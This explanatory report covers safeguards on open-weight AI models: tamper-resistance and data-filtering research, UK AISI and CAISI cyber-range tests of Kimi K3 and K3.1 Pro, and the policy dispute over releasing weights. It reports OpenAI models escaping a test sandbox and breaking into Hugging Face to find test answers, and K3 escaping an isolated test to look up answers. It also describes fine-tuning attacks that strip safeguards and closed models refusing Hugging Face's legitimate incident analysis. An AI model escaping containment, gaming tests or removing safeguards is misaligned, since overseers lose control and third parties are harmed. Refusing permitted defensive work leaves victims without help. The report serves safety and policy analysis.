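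The defences were more useful against a weak attacker. When the attack was limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples, a well-tuned defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it only reduced another's to 0.41. The researchers also tuned two defences against a full-strength version of the same attack, and no setting kept the score below 0.82. Such methods could therefore protect a company that fine-tunes a model on slightly contaminated data, but they won't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

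Larger models were no safer in a few preliminary tests. Under one attack, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. TamperBench tests whether a model will help with harmful requests, and it did not include models with filtered training data, so its poor results are not evidence about Deep Ignorance. They are also a slightly unfair measure of TAR, which had reported only modest success with refusals.

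### Safeguards that fail without retraining

All these step counts assume that an attacker has to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that well-known methods that need no fine-tuning raised attack success against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures in three models, one of which got its safeguards from specially prepared training data.

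A model could thus withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and still fail against someone who does no fine-tuning. The failure of the model with specially prepared data fits the distinction between facts and behaviour. Its developers had tried to teach it to behave safely, but a user with full control of a model can often override its behaviour. Missing knowledge is harder to overcome, though a user can supply it in a prompt.

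### What a good test of tamper resistance includes

Much of the disagreement about TAR arose because its makers had covered few kinds of attack. Testers should repeat each attack with different random seeds, training data and software, and report the worst result alongside the average. They can't try every attack, and Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which attacks are essential and which are redundant. TamperBench's automatic search helps, but it explores only the kinds of attack its makers included.

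A fixed list of attacks also favours the defender, who can tune the defence until it passes, whereas a real attacker studies the defence first. Qi and colleagues broke TAR most reliably after working out why some attacks had failed, and they recommend designing attacks for the defence under test. Tamirisa and colleagues had done some of this, adding attacks to their list as they found ones that broke earlier versions of TAR.

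Test questions need as much care as the attacks. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, almost twice the score from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Without such checks, a high score could come from test-taking shortcuts rather than knowledge of biology, and a drop in the score could mean only that the model had lost the ability to use those shortcuts.

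Finally, the number of steps is a poor measure of how much an attack requires. If each step uses 16 passages of text, 10,000 steps cover 160,000 passages. An attacker who uses 64 passages per step covers as many in 2,500 steps. A developer would learn more about who could carry out the attack from the money, computing time and specialised data it requires. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of safes. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can decide whether that is enough, knowing that the rating doesn't cover an hour's work or a different set of tools.

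### Whether time is worth buying

By that standard, even the best result looks modest. The 10,000-step attack on Deep Ignorance took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at around $200 and argues that safeguards in the weights can at best buy time for other defences. Computing gets cheaper every year, and the file that an attacker downloaded stays the same. To keep an attack beyond a given budget for a number of years, a safeguard must satisfy:

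cost of breaking it today ≥ attacker's budget × (yearly fall in cost)^years

The essay assumes that costs fall each year by a factor of 1.4 from better hardware alone, or 4.2 when better training methods are included. For a safeguard to hold for three years against someone with $10,000, breaking it today would have to cost about $27,000 at the slower rate or about $740,000 at the faster one. The second figure may be too high, because the faster rate is for training a new model to a given standard, and fine-tuning an old one may not get cheaper as quickly.

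A safeguard can't raise an attacker's costs above the cost of training an equivalent model without it. If training costs fall at the faster rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years.

The $200 estimate leaves out the cost of suitable training text, which may be an attacker's largest expense. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP questions and their accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that assembling good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But once somebody shares the data or the altered model, everyone else can get it for free, as happened with the thousands of models without refusals on Hugging Face.

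How the cost of breaking a filter changes with model size is also unknown. If it rises in proportion to the number of weights, an attack that costs $200 on a model with 7 billion weights would cost $20,000 on one with 700 billion. It could also rise more slowly, since larger models learn from fewer examples. The essay's author knew of no published measurements.

Three years could still be valuable if people use them, for example if suppliers of synthetic DNA extend their screening of orders. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list such screening among the priorities for biological security and argue that society must prepare for misuse because prevention will sometimes fail. They describe curating and filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. The UK AI Security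 Institute rates it as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with audits by testers who have full access to the weights.

Filtering is therefore much easier to justify than TAR as a way to delay misuse. In Deep Ignorance, filtering added less than 1% to the computation and did no measurable harm to the model's general knowledge, so a developer gives up little even if the protection lasts only a year or two. TAR made the model much less useful, and its protection sometimes disappeared when testers ran the same attack again. Neither justifies publishing a model that would be dangerous without it. Saad Hossain, who led the TamperBench study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a published model will stay safe if someone is determined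 to change it.

Filtering training data also protects little if only some developers do it, because an attacker can download a model from a developer who doesn't. Getting all developers to filter may be easier than getting them to adopt most other safety measures. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers could easily share filters for material such as weapons protocols, and that none of them gains anything by training on it.

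## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: hacking ability in downloadable models

Moonshot, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. It had filtered hacking material out of the model's training data, although hacking is difficult to separate from ordinary programming. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested Moonshot's recent models.

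### How testers measure hacking ability

AISI gives models both short and long tasks. A short task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest short tasks suit someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. For long tasks, AISI uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

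Both institutes have also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner did not intend. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repaired it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 marks per flaw, and the first, simple ones are for making the program crash. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. A model could score 31% without achieving this, by earning five marks on every flaw.

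CAISI combines results from several benchmarks on one scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

### A gap of four to seven months

AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

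The estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months before it. The estimate therefore fits the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. AISI gives less weight to the result on ranges because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

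CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But a few months can make a large difference when closed models are improving quickly:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

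GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests from CAISI. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build working exploits but didn't sound criminal. CAISI left the model's refusals in place for these tests, so the results show the least that an attacker could get from it.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for the model being weaker when failed attempts carry no penalty.

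### Kimi K3, tested days before its weights came out

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) gives more exact ExploitBench scores for K3 and the US models in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

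| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 earned about five of the 16 marks per flaw, so it made some progress on many of them without gaining full control through any. GLM-5.2 scored 2.6 points higher here than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between tests mean little. K3's 44-point deficit is far too large to be explained by that variation.

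K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it was built with a route for the attack and had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

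The testers had switched off the filters around the US models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Their overall estimate of K3's ability depended on ExploitBench alone. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights.

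The Decoder suggested that K3 was weak at exploits because of distillation. If Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Claude, few of them would have concerned advanced hacking, since Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. However, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that K3 lagged more in staying reliable and efficient through a long operation than in basic security knowledge. K3.1 Pro's results fit Irregular's account better.

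### What Moonshot removed and what remained

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its apps and online services on 23 October and published the weights the following month. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and hacking tasks from its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot kept general programming in both.

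According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI, by contrast, had trained GLM-5.3 on added security data and on practice tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws. The model became better at building exploits than its designers had expected, and Z.AI delayed publishing the weights because of the risk.

Moonshot measured the effect of its cuts by training a second version of K3.1 Pro without them. It then ran both on an unpublished test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

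| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with hacking data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, open weights | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| K3 | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the number of tasks K3.1 Pro failed and moved it from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it. But the unfiltered version had improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and filtering reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, in the released model.

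### How general skill replaced the missing data

To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict how the program will behave, write something that makes it misbehave, and learn from each failed attempt. Debugging involves nearly the same steps, so practice at repairing software also builds skill at attacking it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of work.

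The score on Moonshot's test of long programming projects rose only from about 56% to 61%, which seems a small gain to produce so large a jump in hacking ability. Part of the explanation may be that an exploit needs many steps in a row to go right. With 20 independent steps and a 95% chance of getting each one right, a model would succeed 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. It could improve this much by making fewer mistakes and recovering from them better, without learning anything new about hacking. Irregular had found that K3 lacked this kind of reliability.

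K3.1 Pro was also built on K3, so filtering the later training data could keep out new hacking material but could not erase what K3 had already learned. Deep Ignorance, by contrast, studied models trained from scratch on filtered data. Moonshot's result therefore doesn't show how well a model would hack if its developer had filtered all the training data from the start. That developer would have to decide what to do with ordinary bug reports, security patches and manuals, which teach a model to write safe software but also describe how unsafe software fails.

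The result also counts against The Decoder's explanation. If K3 had been weak mainly because it was trained on too few examples of hacking, removing such examples from its successor's training should have kept that model weak too.

### What Moonshot's own test cannot show

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the most useful part of Moonshot's results. Both took the same test, so tasks that were too easy would have raised both scores. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because outsiders can't see the tasks, check whether similar ones appeared in training, or tell how many attempts each model had. The best score was 90.5%, which also leaves little room to distinguish a good hacker from an outstanding one. Moonshot acknowledges that K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, but this test could make the gap look smaller than it is.

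Testers also need to know how a model reached its answers. According to Constantin, K3 escaped from another test's isolated environment in August and found the answers online.

Moonshot's figures are for the model as released, but an attacker with the weights can train it further on hacking. The unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what this could restore, much as OpenAI's altered gpt-oss did for biology, though a specialist might get it above 90.5%. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion weights, about 25 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model, so few people could afford to retrain it on their own hardware. However, if one group retrained it and shared the result, others could use it without doing the training themselves.

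Finally, AISI tested whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which tests of individual flaws don't measure. In a whole attack, the model must find its way through a network and choose among many possible targets.

### K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on new ranges

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, and AISI has since built harder ranges. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared both models on three of these harder ranges. Mythos 5 represented the best closed models of June 2026.

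The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. The model starts inside the network. In Doing Life Advanced it starts outside, with no passwords and one vulnerable website as its way in, and the machines have up-to-date software. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has no deliberate route for the attacker, and a security review had found no known way to break in. The detailed results come from Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*:

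| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

These samples are too small to show which model is better. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% level. The average number of steps is better evidence that the models are similar, because every attempt contributes to it, including those that failed near the end. By the earlier formula for failed attacks, the 12 failures on Zero Energy are decent evidence only against a success rate above 22%. AISI's conclusion that neither model can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses is plausible,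 but a determined attacker could make many more than 12 attempts.

Each successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, ten attempts would cost $420, or $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 for the single success on the advanced version. Even $420 is small compared with what a criminal might gain from breaking into a company. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

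K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. AISI tested it without a jailbreak or any change to its weights, whereas it tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards disabled. An attacker would therefore not have needed to remove refusals from K3.1 Pro, at least for tasks presented the way AISI did. Moonshot had reduced what the model could do but apparently had not trained it to decline this kind of work. Refusals might at least have hindered people using the model through an online service.

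None of the ranges had human or automated defenders, and the models faced no penalty for triggering alerts. The networks had no cloud services, which many real companies depend on. AISI did not test the models' ability to build new exploits, which was K3's greatest weakness in July. The results are good evidence that K3.1 Pro can plan and carry out a long attack without human help, but weaker evidence about how it would fare against a company that monitors its network, where a failed attempt could alert staff before the next one began.

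### The gap held while the danger grew

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within AISI's July estimate of the gap. The hacking ability of downloadable models has changed much more than the gap has. In July the best open-weight model completed a weakly defended cyber range once in ten attempts, and by the end of the year its successor could sometimes get through a network with basic protections.

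Closed models had improved too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, completed that range in every finished attempt. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed each time. If open-weight models match this result four to seven months after its publication, they will do so between April and July 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

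This forecast extrapolates from a short trend. The gap could widen if developers delay releasing their weights, as Z.AI did, or if closed models make another large jump. It could also close faster than expected, since general training gave K3.1 Pro most of its hacking ability.

### Moonshot's rule about the frontier

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Releasing K3.1 Pro is consistent with this aim if the frontier means the best model anywhere, because GPT-6 Astra can complete a range that K3.1 Pro cannot. That reading would also allow Moonshot to publish a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, even if it were far more capable than any model people could already download.

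The best closed model is often the wrong baseline for judging how much harm a release adds. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to partners it trusts, and companies put filters around the models they offer to everyone. Criminals who can't get past these measures gain a great deal from an unrestricted model of equal ability. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level on its ranges, so the release extended what was openly available without breaking Moonshot's rule. The word "absolute" may also mislead, because the limit rises whenever a closed model improves. OpenAI's threshold for gpt-oss, by contrast, did not depend on what competitors had released.

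The rule still offers some protection. If Moonshot keeps to it, defenders with access to the best closed models will have a stronger tool than attackers who rely on Kimi, and some months to use it before Moonshot catches up. Moonshot also gave up part of its model's ability and published an estimate of how much, which lets others judge whether filtering is worthwhile. A stronger rule would also compare each release with existing open-weight models and set a fixed limit that no release could exceed.

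### Whether defenders gain more

Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The model also won't refuse a legitimate security test, whereas closed models sometimes do because their filters misclassify defensive work as an attack.

The benefit depends on whether a program's owner uses the model to find and fix flaws before an attacker uses it to find them. Suppose a program has 50 flaws and the model can find 40 of them. If the owner finds and fixes those 40, an attacker with the same model will probably find few of the remaining ten, because the model tends to miss the same ones. If the owner never runs the model, the attacker has 40 flaws to choose from. Owners of old systems that get little attention are the least likely to search for flaws or to have someone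 who can repair them, so attackers may gain most in the case that is Moonshot's best example of the benefit.

AISI's ranges test only attacks, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. K3.1 Pro failed every attempt against Zero Energy, the best-protected network, which shows that defences make a difference. But it got through in three of ten attempts on the Doing Life network, which already followed basic guidance. AISI advises organisations to invest in basic protections. On this evidence, they also need someone watching for alerts, which nobody responded to in the simulations.

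## The dispute over whether to release weights

In July 2024 the NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications policy, advised against restricting the release of model weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended that the government watch for signs of danger and prepare to act on them. President Biden had ordered the study the previous October, and 332 people and organisations sent comments. The dispute resumed in 2026, when the models were far more capable and large companies on both sides had money at stake.

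### Why the NTIA advised waiting

The NTIA considered only the marginal risk of open weights, compared with similar closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights already published. It found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet did. It was unsure how much open weights added to the risk of hacking, since attackers could already download free tools.

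The agency also expected that restrictions would slow research on AI safety and might push investment and talent to countries with looser rules, while foreign developers could keep publishing their own models. Restrictions could also miss existing misuse. The study left out models with fewer than 10 billion weights, but people were already using much smaller ones to make sexual images of children.

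The NTIA left open the possibility of later restrictions. It wanted the government to choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and work out possible responses in advance. It proposed tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. A restriction has to take effect within that time. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the runway for hacking was four to seven months. The NTIA's study alone took nine months from Biden's order to publication. A government that starts studying a danger when it first appears in a closed model would therefore probably finish too late.

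Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a release is dangerous may come only afterwards, as the NTIA acknowledged. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that governments should not wait for such proof. They want developers to open models in tiers, and only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

The NTIA proposed testing leading closed models to preview what open ones would soon be able to do. This works as long as open models stay behind, but the agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI now does some of the testing, but the scores have no effect unless someone has set a limit beforehand.

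### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend and reached some internal data and passwords. Five days later OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced and its usual classifiers switched off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

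Hugging Face used language models to work out what an intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried closed models through their developers' paid services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

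A false positive is usually a nuisance, but this one hindered a victim during an emergency. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) quotes Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue, who concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". Hugging Face is more cautious in its own disclosure, where it writes that the experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models and advises defenders to prepare, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

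Closed developers could instead give vetted defenders access to models with fewer safeguards. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that these developers should rethink who gets which abilities and keep the safeguards for everyone else. OpenAI has such a programme and admitted Hugging Face after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had already been a member, a closed model might have helped from the start.

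Vetted access helps only defenders who apply in time and whom the developer approves. It also wouldn't have kept the stolen passwords on Hugging Face's own machines. But a town council under attack is unlikely to have the hardware or staff to run GLM-5.2 itself. It would probably call a security company, and developers could vet a few hundred security companies much more easily than every council and hospital. Vetted access could therefore meet much of the need, except where the data has to stay in-house.

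The case shows that safeguards can block legitimate work, but not how often they do. It also provides little evidence about whether outsiders misuse closed models more than open ones, because the intruding models were running inside OpenAI with their safeguards deliberately weakened. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their guide to open-weight risks because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

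### Research, privacy and outside scrutiny

Besides helping researchers, published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and let red teams attack a model with the same access a criminal would have. A developer could keep some of these benefits by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, but it would then be choosing who scrutinises its model. The University of Waterloo team didn't need permission to test 21 models in TamperBench, and a developer might not have welcomed the results. Scrutiny is less useful when the developer can't fix copies already in circulation, but it can still help improve the next model.

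Closed developers find the privacy argument harder to answer, because their customers have to send them data. However, most work that people want to keep private, such as summarising medical notes, doesn't need a model that can break into a network. Privacy is therefore a strong argument for publishing good models but a weaker one for publishing the most capable. Hugging Face's investigation was an exception, because it required both secrecy and knowledge of hacking.

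### Competition and the spread of power

A small company that builds its product on an open model avoids the risk that a closed developer will cut it off once it becomes a competitor. But the NTIA warned that large companies can use open releases to entrench themselves, by setting the standards others follow and benefiting from volunteers' improvements.

Companies may also support open models because they sell related services. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) attributes Microsoft's and Amazon's enthusiasm for open-source AI partly to the business they do hosting other people's models. Microsoft's cloud service offers more than 11,000 models. If models are cheap and plentiful, customers have more money left for hosting, just as cheap printers help to sell ink.

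Another objection is that nobody will pay to train the best models if competitors soon give away something similar. The policy analyst Dean Ball calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. So far investors do not seem discouraged. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI within about a week of signing a public letter supporting open weights. That could change if open models fully caught up with closed ones.

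Open weights also give countries access to AI they could not build. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Other countries can download a finished model and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Nobody can take that model away from them, although they still depend on a foreign developer for the next one.

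The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave these countries a reason to worry. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic had to suspend the model for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Companies that relied on Fable 5 lost it without warning, whereas a downloaded model would have remained available to companies and criminals alike.

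### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Supporters of release often argue that open models help defenders most. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects this as a general rule. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wants testing before release to settle such questions.

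The balance is different in software because a company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, although writing one that works and getting people to install it take longer. Defense One reports that after Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of companies, the number of software flaws that researchers disclosed quickly doubled, and so did the number of patches. This is good evidence that capable models help defenders. It also supports giving defenders access first, since attackers could not download Mythos while defenders worked on the patches.

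A head start helps only the defenders who use it to install repairs. Julie Merz, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in July 2026 that within a year criminals would be locking the computers of rural hospitals and city councils everywhere and demanding ransoms. This is a forecast by an employee of a closed developer, but the organisations she named are the slowest to install repairs.

### Whether closed models are safer in practice

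Opponents of release argue that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall them, monitor their use or keep the safeguards in place. The French company Mistral ruled out any recall of its Mixtral 8x7b model by publishing it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

Developers cannot recall weights once they have released them, and how much this matters depends on the kind of misuse. A model's knowledge of software flaws loses value as people fix those flaws, so a hacking model from 2026 may be a modest threat in 2030. Knowledge of how to make a biological virus more dangerous stays useful for much longer.

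Critics of closed models reply that the safeguards on those models fail too. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, through OpenAI's own service, undid its safety training for less than $0.20. The industry letter of July 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes, also argues that closed models are not inherently safe. But a provider can screen the examples that customers submit, and the NTIA noted that such measures don't reliably work on models whose weights are public.

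The practical difference is how long a successful attack keeps working. If the periods don't overlap:

share of the year a closed model is exposed = (jailbreaks found per year × days each one works) / 365

A closed model's safety depends on how quickly its developer blocks jailbreaks. If attackers find four serious jailbreaks a year and each works for ten days, the model is exposed for 40 days, or 11% of the year. If they find twelve and each works for 30 days, it is exposed for 360 days and is hardly safer than a downloadable model. Anthropic retrained its classifier within weeks of the Amazon researchers' report, but it left filters off some of its contractors' chats for 11 months.

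Closed models currently seem harder for unskilled attackers to misuse than open-weight models. Claude's safeguards obstructed even Hugging Face's legitimate work, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. The difference is probably smaller for skilled attackers, who have more ways around the safeguards.

Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse seen on closed services to infer how people misuse similar open models, which would be impossible if everyone moved to private copies.

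A model's weights may be expensive to run even though they are cheap to copy. At four bits per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights takes up 1.5 terabytes, the combined memory of about 47 home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use Kimi K3.1 Pro will therefore have to rent computers or pay a company that hosts it. This barrier is unlikely to last, because running models is getting cheaper. According to figures Gomes cites, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

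### Whether one country's ban can work

Once a developer publishes weights, people around the world can have copies within minutes. The journalist Tony Peng argues that an American ban would stop honest American companies and researchers, but criminals abroad would still download the model.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) compares this argument with the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. Most people get models from large sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push a dangerous model onto the dark web, where fewer people would find it.

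Both arguments are partly right, because a ban affects some attackers more than others. If a ban stopped 90% of 1,000 would-be fraudsters but only 10% of 20 skilled attackers, 100 fraudsters and 18 skilled attackers would remain. That would be a large success if the main worry is fraud, but close to a failure if it is a pandemic. A ban is also more effective against a model that needs a data centre than against one that runs on a laptop.

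Gomes argues that restrictions move activity to places where nobody can watch it, and points to smuggling under the American controls on chip exports. Prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The example shows that people evade controls, but also that evasion can be risky and expensive. Weights are much easier to smuggle, since a copy costs nothing and fits on a disk.

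Just Security raises another objection to a US ban that covers only American releases. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever Washington does, so a ban would turn them towards Chinese ones. This objection is weaker against MacCarthy's proposal, which would cover every model sold in the United States. He admits that American law can't easily reach foreign data centres and wants cooperation with China to cover them. The two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, but this falls well short of an agreement to withhold weights.

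### Distillation and the talk of a ban on Chinese models

American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If a developer distils a closed model and publishes the result, anyone can download a model that has some of the closed model's ability without the filters around it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence.

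In July 2026, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 was attracting attention, news reports described a revived push in the administration to ban Chinese models. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting these models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table".

A ban on open weights would be a poor remedy for distillation, which concerns how a developer trained a model. A company could still distil a competitor's model if it kept the result closed. The ban would also prevent companies that trained their models honestly from publishing the weights. Distillation is also a common technique with many legitimate uses.

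### Nvidia's letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face among the first 25 signatories. The letter asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" and did not mention China. Microsoft's published version proposes targeted laws and contracts against unlawful copying of closed models, instead of sweeping restrictions on the technique used to copy them.

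The list grew to 235 signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists three measures he wanted instead: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

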